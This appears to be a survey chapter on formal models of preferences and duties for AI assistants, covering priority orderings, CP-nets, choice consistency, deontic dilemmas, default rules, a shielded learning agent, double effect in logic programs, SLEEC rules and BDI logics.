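It is easier to ask people what matters to them, and in what order, than to have them rank a million descriptions of the world. Johan van Benthem, Davide Grossi and Fenrong Liu took this approach in *Deontics = Betterness + Priority* (2010), which pairs the betterness ordering of states with a priority ordering of properties. They think of the priority ordering as a law that makes a standard of behaviour explicit.

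A priority graph shows which properties take precedence over others. In the simplest case, it is a list ordered from most to least important, and the better of two worlds is the one that has the most important property on which they differ.

Two properties are enough for Chisholm's example. Put "he goes" first, and "he tells them if and only if he goes" second. From best to worst, the worlds are then:

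1. He goes and tells them (both properties hold).
2. He goes unannounced (only the first holds).
3. He stays at home and says nothing (only the second holds).
4. He tells them and stays at home (neither holds).

If we reverse the list of properties, the second and third worlds change places, but all three of Chisholm's duties are still true. The two lists disagree only about a case he did not describe, in which the man's phone is dead and he cannot tell anyone anything. He ought to go anyway if going comes first, but if accurate notice comes first he ought to stay at home, which seems absurd. Settling this case would take a record of his ranked reasons, not just of his three duties.

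*Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) develops this two-level approach and applies it to the standard scenarios in which one duty arises from breaking another. Van Benthem and Liu extend it to changing obligations in *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*. Adding a reason at the top of the list can reverse any comparison determined by the reasons below it. In a strict list, no number of lesser reasons can outweigh a greater one, so someone who ranks punctuality just above kindness will be on time however many people she has to disappoint.

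### Orderings from values

Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, derives preferences from values without ranking the values at all. Besides the usual connectives, his language has four kinds of formula for each agent i:

- K_i φ means that i knows that φ.
- V_i φ means that i considers φ a valuable state of affairs.
- [⪯_i]φ means that φ is true in every world that i considers at least as good as this one.
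- id_i means that this world is ideal for i.

An agent's values determine her preferences between worlds. World v is at least as good as world w for her if and only if v satisfies every one of her values that w satisfies. A world is ideal for her if it satisfies all her values. She compares only worlds that are possible as far as she knows.

Lorini's logic places very few constraints on values. For example, Mary is planning a party, and her friends Ann and Bob have just split up. She values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, but she does not value inviting both, since they would embarrass each other and the other guests. Lorini concludes that V(a) ∧ V(b) ∧ ¬V(a ∧ b) must be consistent, as it is in his logic.

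But this does not stop Mary from preferring to invite both, because the world in which both come satisfies both her values and is ideal for her if she has no others. She loses that preference only if she has a third value, such as that nobody is embarrassed. Inviting only Ann, inviting only Bob and inviting both then each satisfy a different pair of her three values. No pair includes another, so Mary cannot rank the three options. Lorini allows an agent to choose anything that no known alternative beats, so she may rationally choose any of them. Inviting neither is not a rational choice, because it satisfies only one value and is worse than inviting Ann alone.

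The logic gives more definite results when an agent can satisfy all its values together. In another of Lorini's examples, an obstacle blocks two robots from their battery charger. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other. A robot can charge only if at least one of them removes the obstacle, and it exploits the other if it leaves the other to do all the work. Each robot therefore helps to remove the obstacle in all its ideal worlds, and it cannot rationally choose to refrain.

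Lorini also defines what happens when an agent adopts a new value ψ. Every pair in which a world without ψ was at least as good as a world with ψ drops out of her ordering. This has three effects:

- If she was indifferent between the two worlds, she now prefers the one with ψ.
- If she already preferred the one with ψ, nothing changes.
- If she preferred the one without ψ, she can no longer compare them.

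Suppose that Anna's only relevant value is that people in greater need go first, so she prefers swapping places and being late to keeping her place and being on time. If she then comes to value punctuality too, each option satisfies a value that the other does not, and she can no longer rank them. Adding a value only removes comparisons, so it can never reverse a strict preference or rank options that were incomparable before. An assistant that kept discovering values in its user would break some ties, but it would find more and more options that it could not rank.

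Lorini suggests counting satisfied values instead, which makes every pair of worlds comparable but gives all values equal weight. Anna's two options would then tie. He leaves values with different weights or priorities to future work, but a priority list is already one way to represent them. If punctuality were above need on Anna's list, she would prefer to keep her place.

### Preferences other things equal

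People rarely state preferences between whole worlds. They say things like "I prefer red wine to white if there is meat", and assume the rest of the meal is the same. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores such statements. As Awad, Levine and colleagues explain in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), each variable has a table that ranks its values, and the ranking may depend on the values of other variables, called its parents.

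Chisholm's example can be written as a small CP-net. The first variable is whether the man goes, and its table has one line, which ranks going above staying. The second variable is whether he tells his neighbours, and its parent is the first. If he goes, telling is better than not telling; if he stays, not telling is better.

One outcome is better than another if a chain of "worsening flips" leads from the first to the second, where each flip changes one variable to a less preferred value. In the man's case, the chain starts from the world in which he goes and tells his neighbours. Changing "tells" to "does not tell" makes it worse, because he is going. Changing "goes" to "stays" makes it worse again. Changing "does not tell" back to "tells" also makes it worse, because he is staying at home. This gives the same ordering as the priority list that puts going first. That going unannounced is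 better than staying at home in silence follows from "going is better than staying, other things equal", though the man never stated it.

Some pairs of outcomes have no chain between them, because preferences that hold only when other things are equal do not settle trade-offs. Suppose Anna prefers swapping to keeping her place, and being on time to being late, and neither preference depends on the other. Then swapping and being late is not comparable with keeping her place and being on time, because moving from either outcome to the other improves one thing and worsens the other.

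A program can quickly find the best outcome if no variable depends on itself through a circle of parents. It gives each variable its preferred value, setting parents before the variables that depend on them. But checking whether one given outcome is better than another is computationally hard in general. An assistant will often need to make this comparison, since the best outcome may be unavailable and it must choose between two imperfect ones.

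Standard CP-nets also cannot represent facts that nobody has a preference about. Awad and colleagues describe John, who never wants anyone to cut the line at the airport, but elsewhere lets people cut if he is on time. His location affects his preference, but he does not rank locations. Awad and colleagues therefore add separate variables for the scenario and for people's evaluation of it, to model judgements about queue-jumping that they collected in a study.

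### Choices from menus

All these methods start with what people think is better, whereas the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced, starts with what they choose. It uses a choice function, which gives a person's choice from every menu, or set of available options. Donati and colleagues represent dispositions in nearly the same way, but add a setting to each menu and describe each action by four moral ratings.

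Lewis shows when a choice function and an ordering are interchangeable. An ordering of finitely many options gives a choice function that picks the best option from each menu. Conversely, we can rank x at least as high as y if a person picks x from the menu {x, y}, but this gives an ordering only if the person's choices from different menus are consistent with one another.

Contraction consistency requires that if a person picks x from a large menu, she also picks x from any smaller menu drawn from it that still contains x. It is also called Chernoff's condition, after a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff, and the economist Amartya Sen later labelled it condition α. For someone who picks exactly one action from every menu in a fixed setting, α is enough to guarantee an ordering. Suppose she picks x over y, and y over z, when she has only those two to choose from. She can't pick y from {x, y, z},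 because α would then require her to pick y over x, and she can't pick z, because α would then require her to pick z over y. She therefore picks x, and by α she also picks x over z, so her pairwise choices are transitive.

- If she picked y, then by α she would pick y from {x, y}, but she picks x.
- If she picked z, then by α she would pick z from {y, z}, but she picks y.
- So she picks x, and by α she also picks x from {x, z}.

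Her choices from pairs therefore never form a cycle, so they rank all the actions. By α again, if she picks an action from a larger menu, she also picks it over each other action on that menu when offered only those two. Her pick is therefore the top-ranked action on the menu.

If a person may accept several actions as equally good, α alone does not guarantee that her choices come from a preference relation between pairs of options. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) cites Sen's result that they do exactly when they satisfy both α and a second condition, γ. Condition γ requires that if she accepts an action from each of two menus, she also accepts it from the two combined.

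The proof uses her choices from menus of two and three. Junnan He objects in *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (2012) that economists cannot observe such choices in real life. The L'Aquila questionnaire is limited in the opposite way, because each of its thirteen scenarios offers only two actions, to do something or refrain. The only smaller menus contain a single action, so α cannot fail, and consistent answers to all thirteen scenarios would be no evidence that the respondent has an ordering.

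### The lightest shift

People do violate α. Donati and colleagues give the example of someone who tends to choose the apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but the peach from just an apple and a peach. No single ordering fits both choices, because the apple would have to rank both above and below the peach. On the behaviourist definition, which requires the same choice at every opportunity, this person prefers neither the apple nor the peach to the other.

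Moral choices can have the same pattern for a good reason. Suppose Anna is the first to sign up for a volunteer rota and thinks it unfair to take the easiest shift. Offered a light, a medium and a heavy shift, she takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the heavy shift, she takes the heavy one. She violates α by following one simple principle. Sen's example is a person who always takes the second-largest piece of cake.

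One reply is that we have described Anna's options badly. Taking the medium shift when a lighter one is free is a different act from taking it when it is the lightest, so she never faces the same options twice and never violates α. This seems right about Anna, but the reply works equally well for the apple and the peach. If every change of menu creates new options, α is uninformative because no pattern of choices can violate it.

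In the 2026 model, the four ratings depend on the setting and the action but not on the other actions available. The medium shift therefore has the same ratings in both menus unless the designer adds a feature such as "a lighter shift is free" to the setting. Donati and colleagues instead allow a person to have both a disposition to choose the heavy shift from two options and a disposition to choose the medium shift from three.

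Other violations look more like weakness or error. Donati and colleagues mention that researchers have observed menu effects particularly in choices that involve self-control. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, proves that a certain weakening of α is equivalent to supposing that the person has preferences but does not fully perceive them. An assistant should respect Anna's fairness about shifts, but it would serve a confused shopper better by helping her see what she prefers. The two kinds of choice may have the same form, so the assistant needs to know the person's reasons.

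### What dispositions add and what they lose

A set of dispositions can record far more patterns of choice than an ordering can. With three actions, there are 24 ways to pick one action from every menu, and only 6 of them fit an ordering. With four actions, there are 20,736 ways, and only 24 of them fit an ordering.

The extra freedom is that choices can depend on the menu. An ordering of worlds can already represent choices that depend on circumstances. For example, Anna may swap places on an ordinary day but keep her place when she is about to miss a train, and the ordering can represent this because the train is part of the world. We could also include the menu in each world and so represent her choice of shifts. But two worlds with different menus are never options in the same choice, so the ordering would then be no more than a list of separate choices.

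The drawback of unrestricted dispositions is that each recorded choice implies very little about the others. Ten actions make 1,013 menus with at least two members. Anna's ordering of the ten determines what she would pick from every menu, whereas unrestricted dispositions have to cover each menu separately or rely on an extra rule for carrying a choice from one menu to another. A single choice also gives no information about how she compares the actions she did not pick. If she takes the medium shift and the organiser then cancels it, the assistant cannot infer from that choice which of the other two she would rather have.

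Dispositions also do not represent the difference between better and worse ways of failing. A disposition can represent that Chisholm's man says nothing when he stays at home, but not that he ought to have gone. Because each disposition leads to exactly one action, it does not distinguish a firm preference from a tie or an inability to compare. If Mary cannot rank her options and invites only Ann because an invitation has to go out tonight, her recorded disposition will be the same as that of a host who never wanted Bob there.

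## Moral dilemmas and rules with exceptions

Anna faces a moral dilemma when she ought to give up her place in the queue but has also promised to collect a child at five, and cannot do both. These two duties contradict each other in the best-known version of deontic logic, which seems the natural logic for recording them.

### Why the standard logic excludes dilemmas

Two principles produce the contradiction. Agglomeration combines duties: if A ought to be the case and B ought to be the case, then A and B ought to be the case together. "Ought implies can" means that nothing impossible is obligatory. Let A mean that Anna swaps places, B that she collects the child on time, and ◇ that something is possible. The argument is then:

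1. O(A). Anna ought to swap.
2. O(B). She ought to collect the child on time.
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B). She cannot do both.
4. O(A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
5. ◇(A ∧ B), from line 4 because ought implies can.
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

Reasoning with possible worlds gives the same result. If Anna swaps in every ideal world and is on time in every ideal world, she does both in all of them. But she can't do both in any possible world, so there would be no ideal worlds, which contradicts the standard account's assumption that there is at least one.

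Giving up agglomeration is not enough to avoid the contradiction. Standard deontic logic also has a principle of inheritance, by which O(A) implies O(B) if B must hold whenever A does. Anna can be on time only if she does not swap, so her duty to be on time implies a duty not to swap. But the axiom O(A) → ¬O(¬A), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "No Conflicts", rules out a duty not to swap if she has a duty to swap.

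If we instead delete this axiom and "ought implies can", but keep agglomeration and inheritance, Anna's duties to swap and not to swap combine into O(A ∧ ¬A). A contradiction implies every sentence, so by inheritance everything is obligatory, including acts unrelated to the swap. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and any logic that allows dilemmas has to prevent it.

### Which principle to give up

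Many philosophers keep the logic and deny that there are real dilemmas. W. D. Ross distinguished a prima facie duty, which holds unless something weightier opposes it, from what a person actually ought to do. On this view, Anna has two prima facie duties but only one actual duty. If she ought to swap, she may still have to ring the school, because breaking a promise can create a duty to warn or apologize even when the promise is outweighed. Sometimes neither duty is weightier, as when a rescuer can save only one of two identical twins. The rescuer then ought to save one or the other, O(A ∨ B), but neither O(A) nor O(B) is true.

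Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that this misdescribes moral conflict, which he thought was more like a conflict between desires than one between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs are incompatible and gives one up has no reason to regret losing it. But an unsatisfied desire can persist as regret, and he thought an unfulfilled duty can too. Regret is weak evidence of a duty, though, since a careful driver who hits a child will feel terrible despite having done nothing wrong.

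Williams kept "ought implies can" and rejected agglomeration. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and "ought" might behave like "want". In 1973, Bas van Fraassen also rejected unrestricted agglomeration. Both philosophers have to give up the No Conflicts axiom too, but they can still deny that A ∧ ¬A is ever obligatory, so conflicting obligations do not lead to explosion.

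Dropping agglomeration also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose Anna ought to phone or write to her sister today, and she ought not to phone because the baby is asleep. She clearly ought to write, but an assistant could not conclude this without agglomeration, which combines her two duties into a single duty to phone or write and not to phone. Van Fraassen considered a repair that combines duties only when a person can fulfil them together. The default rules below work in a similar way.

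Lou Goble restricts inheritance instead. In his DPM logics, O(A) implies O(B) only if A requires B and A is permissible, meaning that there is no duty to avoid A. The contradiction A ∧ ¬A is never permissible in this sense, so nothing follows from a duty to bring it about. That duty still exists, however, so "ought implies can" is false in these logics. In the example of Anna's sister, users also have to add the premise that writing without phoning is permissible. In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (2012), Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus strengthen Goble's logics so that users no longer have to supply such premises.

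Ruth Barcan Marcus questioned what it means for a moral code to be inconsistent. She imagined a card game with two rules: black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when one player turns over a red ace and the other a black two, but Marcus still calls them consistent because in some possible deals no such pair comes up. By the same standard, a moral code is consistent if in some possible world everyone obeys all of it. Anna's two duties pass this test, since on some days nobody behind her needs her place. Almost any code a designer would write also passes, so the test rules out few bad ones. Marcus concluded, more practically, that people should arrange their lives to avoid dilemmas. An assistant could do some of this for Anna by checking her calendar before joining the queue.

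### Default rules with priorities

None of these responses determines what Anna's assistant should do next. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) treats reasons as default rules, which stronger rules can override. A theory in his system consists of the facts, the rules, and an ordering that ranks some rules above others but may leave some pairs unranked.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out the definitions. Take any set of rules that an agent might act on. Relative to that set:

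- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set.
- A rule is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from the same material.
- A rule is defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, excludes its own.

A rule is binding relative to a set of rules if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The set is acceptable if it consists of exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Horty calls such a set a "proper scenario".

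Suppose that Anna has a need rule, "if someone behind you is in greater need, swap", and a promise rule, "if you have an appointment, keep your place". Both premises are true, but she cannot follow both rules, and neither has priority. This leaves four sets of rules to check. The empty set is not acceptable, because both rules are triggered and nothing conflicts with them, so both are binding but neither is in the set. The set of both rules is not acceptable either, because their conclusions exclude each other, so neither rule is binding. The set with only the need rule is acceptable, because the need rule is binding and its conclusion makes the promise rule conflicted. By the same reasoning, the set with only the promise rule is also acceptable.

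If the promise rule has priority, it defeats the need rule, and the only acceptable set contains just the promise rule. The need rule remains in the theory and applies on days when Anna has no appointment.

When there are two acceptable sets, Horty offers two ways to determine what ought to be done, both using the same rules. On the conflict account, something is obligatory if it follows from at least one acceptable set. Anna then ought to swap and ought to keep her place, but she has no duty to do both, because no acceptable set contains both rules. This is close to van Fraassen's position. On the disjunctive account, something is obligatory only if it follows from every acceptable set, so Anna only has to do one or the other, as someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist would say.

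The definition of defeat has an awkward consequence when three rules interact. Suppose Anna has promised a friend a lift. Her mother then asks for the car, and her mother's requests have priority over promises to friends. But her mother has been drinking, and the rule against giving a car to a drunk driver has priority over both. Anna ought not to hand over the car, and since she still has it, she should presumably give the friend a lift. The definitions do not give this result, because the mother's request is still triggered and ranks above the promise. The request therefore defeats the promise, even though a stronger rule has defeated the request. A designer who uses these priorities needs to test for such chains.

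### A robot at a bridge

Baum and colleagues added default rules to a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent moves on a grid with land to the north and south and a narrow bridge across the water between them. Its task is to carry a package from the northern shore to a point on the southern one as fast as possible. People wander about the grid and sometimes fall off the bridge. The agent also knocks a person into the water if it enters that person's square on the bridge. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out.

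Rewards for fast delivery give the agent no reason to care about any of this. Designers often add a second, moral reward, but they then have to put numbers on moral quality. Baum and colleagues use a "shield" instead, a component that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses among the rest. Two default rules determine what it removes:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

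The program checks whether these duties conflict in the current situation by looking up which single steps could begin to fulfil each one. If the drowning person is right beside the agent, the agent can pull them out without entering the bridge, so both rules are binding. If the agent has to go south across an occupied bridge to reach them, no single step could begin to fulfil both duties, so the program adds the fact that waiting and rescuing exclude each other.

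At first the agent does not rank the two rules, so there are two acceptable sets, and it picks one at random. If it picks the waiting rule, the person drowns. The shield removes the step south and leaves the agent free to stand still, move in the other three directions or pull someone out.

A "moral judge", who can be a human observer, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. If the agent does not already have the rule that this reason supports, it adds the rule. It then ranks the rule above every rule in the set that it acted on. Next time, the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule, and the agent goes south under the only acceptable set. An agent can start with no rules and learn them one by one from such complaints.

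Baum and colleagues point out that people find this kind of feedback natural to give. It is also easier to inspect than a change in a reward function, because anyone can read which rule moved above another.

However, the agent draws a very general conclusion from a single complaint. The judge saw one person drowning and one on the bridge, but the agent will also rank rescuing above waiting when three people are on the bridge, because its rules do not include the number of people. The agent also ranks the new rule above every rule in its chosen set, including any that had nothing to do with the conflict. If a second judge later complains that the agent should have waited, the program will rank each rule above the other. Horty's definition of priority does not allow this circular ranking, and if the program applied the tests anyway, no acceptable set would contain either rule. Baum and colleagues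 leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to start with an automated judge that never contradicts itself.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first working version with a judge of this kind. She separates the two duties more sharply than the earlier design. Not pushing people off the bridge is a constraint that a shield can enforce, while rescuing people is a task the agent has to learn to do well, so she trains a neural network for it separately. In her initial experiments, the agent learned its reasons from the judge's feedback and followed the duties it inferred. She also compared it with an agent that learned from a combined moral and practical reward, and considers the results promising for the reason-based design.

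These experiments test whether an agent can learn and follow its judge's priorities, not whether those priorities are good. Dargasz suggests that an agent which ranks rescue first, and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, especially if the person it pushes then drowns. She also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness. Both matter here, because a small chance of rescuing one person hardly justifies almost certainly drowning another.

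### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

One reason to treat the push more leniently than some other killings is that the rescue does not depend on it. The robot would still reach the drowning person if the bridge were empty. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, turns this into a principle. It may be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a good end, but not as a means to that end.

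In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use a counterfactual to test whether a harm is a means to a goal or a side effect. The program checks whether the goal G would still have been achieved if the harm E had not happened. If not, E was a means to G and the action is impermissible; otherwise, E was a side effect.

They apply the test to a standard pair of cases from the ethics of war. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. A tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that the same number of nearby civilians will die. Each case is written as a short logic program, in which the arrow means "if" and points from cause to effect.

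| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| the war ends ← the enemy is in terror | the war ends ← bombs hit a military target |
| the enemy is in terror ← civilians die | bombs hit a military target ← tactical bombing |
| civilians die ← bombs hit a civilian target | civilians die ← tactical bombing |
| bombs hit a civilian target ← terror bombing | |

Pereira and Saptawijaya adapt the evaluation's three steps from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. First, the program looks for an explanation of why civilians died and the war ended. In the first case, the only explanation is terror bombing. Second, it makes "civilians die" false by switching off the rule that leads to it, and leaves everything else alone. Third, it works out what follows. In the first case, the enemy is no longer terrorized and the war does not end, so the deaths were a means. In the second case, the bombs still hit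 the military target and the war still ends, so the deaths were a side effect.

The second step is needed because "if civilians had not died, the war would not have ended" is true in both cases when read as a material conditional.

In a harder variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them. A large man is on the loop, and his body will stop the trolley. If the trolley had not hit him, the five would have died, so diverting the trolley is impermissible under the counterfactual test. In a psychological study that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, 56 per cent of respondents thought it permissible.

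The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows diverting the trolley by distinguishing acting *in order to* hit the man from acting *because* the trolley will hit him. Pereira and Saptawijaya represent this distinction with a second query: would the trolley have missed the man if nobody had pushed him onto the track? In a version where someone pushes him there, the answer is yes, and the action is impermissible under both doctrines. In the original case the program rejects the counterfactual, which they take to show that diverting the trolley is permissible. But it rejects the counterfactual because nobody pushed the man, so there is nothing to explain in the first step. The query therefore detects whether somebody pushed the man onto the track, which is not quite the same as why the driver diverted the trolley.

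The basic test also gives the wrong answer when the goal has a second sufficient cause. Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a barbecue could have started. Without the lightning, there would still have been a fire. Similarly, if the terror bomber's air force also destroys a munitions factory on the same night, and this alone would have ended the war, then "If civilians had not died, the war would not have ended" is false. The program therefore classifies the deaths as a side effect, even though the bomber killed the civilians to cause terror.

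In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci also questions the doctrine itself, objecting that the bombing cases leave out what the two bombers believe. If both know that hitting the military target would end the war, it is unclear why the terror bomber sets out to kill civilians, and that choice might explain why he seems worse. The two programs avoid this question by giving each bomber only one way to win.

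Saptawijaya and Pereira explain in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* that T. M. Scanlon distinguishes judging whether an action is permissible from judging how someone decided on it. A person can do something permissible for a bad reason. Scanlon argues that intentions usually matter to the second judgement, although he accepts that they sometimes affect permissibility too. If he is right, a test of means and side effects is better suited to reviewing an agent's reasoning afterwards than to choosing its next action.

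Logic programs can also change their rules while they run. In a story in Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, a robot has to rescue a princess by fighting one of two guards. Its first rule allows only fights it has more than a 0.6 chance of surviving, so it chooses a human ninja (0.7) over a giant spider (0.4). The princess then forbids it to kill humans, which leaves no permitted fight, so the robot gives up. When she adds a rule that a knight must save her no matter what, it fights the spider and loses. Each rule worked as intended, but nobody had ranked them, so the princess had to intervene whenever she disliked the result.

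### Rules with "unless"

SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover, let experts such as nurses and lawyers, who are unlikely to write default theories or logic programs, write in ordinary language. Each rule prescribes one action unless some condition holds, in which case it prescribes another. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for obtaining these rules. Their main example is a care robot that a user asks to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If the undressed user is highly distressed, however, it should open them.

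Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate rules with exceptions into classical propositional logic. The word "unless" is the main difficulty. The sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she does not attend if she is in Rome, but this is not part of its meaning, because a speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may join remotely" without contradiction. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow Quine and read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ. The words "in which case χ" add a second conditional, ψ → χ.

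For the curtain rule, let a mean that the user asks, d that she is dressed, and h that she is highly distressed. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation not to open them, and s the obligation to explain. The translation is:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Longer rules follow the same pattern. Each instruction applies if its own condition and all the earlier ones hold but the next exception does not. The last instruction applies if every condition holds. Later exceptions therefore override earlier ones, much as a higher-priority default defeats a lower one, but the priority comes from the order of the exceptions in the sentence.

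*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to treating "unless" as an inclusive "or", as Quine's reading does, and recommends "if, then, else" instead. The objection matters for chains of exceptions that don't specify what to do when they apply. On Quine's reading, "open the curtains unless she is undressed unless she is distressed" requires opening them only if she is dressed and not distressed, so the second exception fails to restore the duty to open them. But when each exception has an "in which case" clause specifying what to do, the translation by Troquard and colleagues is already equivalent to "if, then, else".

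A standard program called a SAT solver can now answer questions about the rule. If the user asks, is undressed and is not distressed, the solver can confirm that n and s follow and that o does not, so the translation has not created an unwanted duty. Designers can also use it to check whether several rules are consistent and whether a particular duty follows from them together. Troquard and colleagues prove that checking whether a duty follows is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although the problem becomes easy if the conditions and duties have a very restricted form.

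The formula also shows what the robot can conclude from partial information. If it knows only that the user has asked, it can conclude only that it should either open the curtains or leave them closed and explain. If it also knows that she is highly distressed, it should open them whether or not she is dressed.

Troquard and colleagues' versions in the programming languages Prolog and Answer Set Programming behave differently because they treat as false anything they cannot establish. A robot that has no information about the user's clothes will assume she is undressed, which is cautious. If it has no information about her mood, it will assume she is not distressed, which may be the wrong default when she is undressed.

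A consistency check can also miss the kind of conflict that is hard to handle in deontic logic. In the formula, o stands for a duty to open the curtains and n for a duty not to, but classical logic treats them as unrelated symbols that can both be true. If one rule led to o and another to n, a solver would find no inconsistency. The designer has to add ¬(o ∧ n) as a premise before the solver can detect the dilemma.

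Other tools look for a wider range of faults and can handle deadlines, such as opening the curtains within 30 minutes. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) checks for rules that conflict whenever they apply, rules that conflict only in some situations, and redundant rules. It also detects sets of rules that make a desirable action impossible or allow an undesirable one. An older tool, SLEECVAL, translates rules into a formal language for timed processes, but *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training find its results hard to interpret. This is a drawback when nurses and lawyers write the rules.

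Troquard and colleagues also use a SLEEC rule to combine a service's policy with its users' soft ethics. An office calls people in numerical order, unless the next person has agreed to give way to people with a certain disability and someone later in the queue has that disability and has agreed to accept priority. In their example, the holder of number 3 gives way to blind people, and the holder of number 5 is blind. If number 5 accepts priority, the program calls number 5 and thanks number 3; otherwise it calls number 3. The rule thus depends on whether the other person wants Anna's place, which her own profile cannot contain. The program's only duties are to call and thank people, so a working system would need another rule to give number 3 a new place in the queue.

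## Agents with beliefs, intentions and duties

An agent can act only on what it believes, even when its duties depend on the facts. The office in the last example can call number 5 ahead of number 3 only if its program has recorded that number 5 is blind. Anna's assistant has the same problem with the rule "if someone behind you is in greater need, swap". If a man in a wheelchair is behind her but the assistant has no information about him, it ought to swap but will keep Anna's place. If it wrongly believes that he is there, it will give up her place unnecessarily.

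Some duties are also about knowledge. The assistant could ask every other assistant in the queue whether its user has a disability. It would then swap when it should, but the people behind Anna may not want a stranger's software to know about their health. To state duties like these, a logic needs operators for what an agent believes, wants and does, as well as for what it ought to do.

### Belief, desire and intention

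The philosopher Michael Bratman set out the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model in 1987. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true. Its desires are outcomes it would like, and they may conflict. An intention is a desire it has committed to, usually with a plan. Anna's assistant may desire both that the man goes first and that Anna leaves by half past four. Once it intends the swap, it stops comparing these desires and starts on the steps, such as contacting the man's assistant and warning the school.

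The philosopher Wiegel, in *SophoLab*, his 2007 thesis at Delft University of Technology, takes three operators from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge:

- (Bel i φ) means that agent i believes φ.
- (Des i φ) means that i desires φ.
- (Int i φ) means that i intends φ.

With the obligation operator O, he can specify how a well-behaved agent should work: (Bel i O(φ)) → (Des i φ) → (Int i φ). If the agent believes that φ is obligatory, it desires φ, and if it desires φ, it intends φ. This rule is a specification for a program. It would describe Anna poorly, because she can believe that she ought to swap without wanting to.

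Wiegel builds his agents in JACK, a software package based on the BDI model. Beliefs are rows in a table, desires are events, and intentions are plans that respond to events. A new belief can trigger a desire, and a plan can change a belief, but a desire cannot change a belief directly. If an assistant built this way wants to keep Anna's place, that desire alone cannot make it believe that nobody behind her needs the place.

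### A duty about private information

Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed deontic-epistemic-action logic, or DEAL, in 2002. It combines three kinds of operator:

- O(φ), P(φ) and F(φ) mean that φ is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. P(φ) is short for ¬O(¬φ), and F(φ) for O(¬φ).
- K_i φ means that agent i knows that φ.
- [i STIT: φ] means that i sees to it that φ.

The third operator, STIT, assigns the duty to a particular agent. "It ought to be the case that the patient knows her diagnosis" leaves open who has to tell her, whereas O([y STIT: K_x A(x)]) requires y to make sure that the patient, x, knows it.

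One of the duties that Wiegel formalizes is that no physician may give anyone health information about a patient without the patient's consent:

∀x ∀y ∀z ((Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x)) → F([y STIT: K_z A(x)]))

It reads as follows:

- ∀x ∀y ∀z: for any people x, y and z,
- Physician(y, x): if y is x's physician
- ∧ ¬Consent(x): and x has not consented,
- → F: then it is forbidden
- [y STIT: …]: that y sees to it
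- K_z A(x): that z knows that A is true of x, for example that x has diabetes.

Under the formula, the physician must not inform an insurer, but he need not stop a colleague from doing so. A second duty, O([y STIT: ¬K_z A(x)]), would require him to see to it that the insurer does not know.

Formalizing the duty also reveals a mistake that is easy to miss in English, which is that "anyone" includes the patient and the physician. Another of Wiegel's formulas obliges physicians to tell patients any fact about their own health. If a patient has not signed a consent form, her physician is therefore both obliged to tell her the diagnosis and forbidden to tell her. Without her consent, he is also forbidden to find out what is wrong with her. Adding the condition that z is neither x nor y fixes both problems.

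General consent would still be too broad, since a patient who tells her doctor about her drinking has not agreed to let him use it to price her insurance. Wiegel therefore labels each piece of information with a "sphere", an idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Each request must include a purpose, which the program compares with the label.

### From a commandment to running agents

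Wiegel translates a moral theory into formulas, then uses the formulas to build software agents. He and Jan van den Berg, one of his supervisors, described this method again in a 2009 article, *Combining Moral Theory, Modal Logic and MAS to Create Well-Behaving Artificial Agents* ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems).

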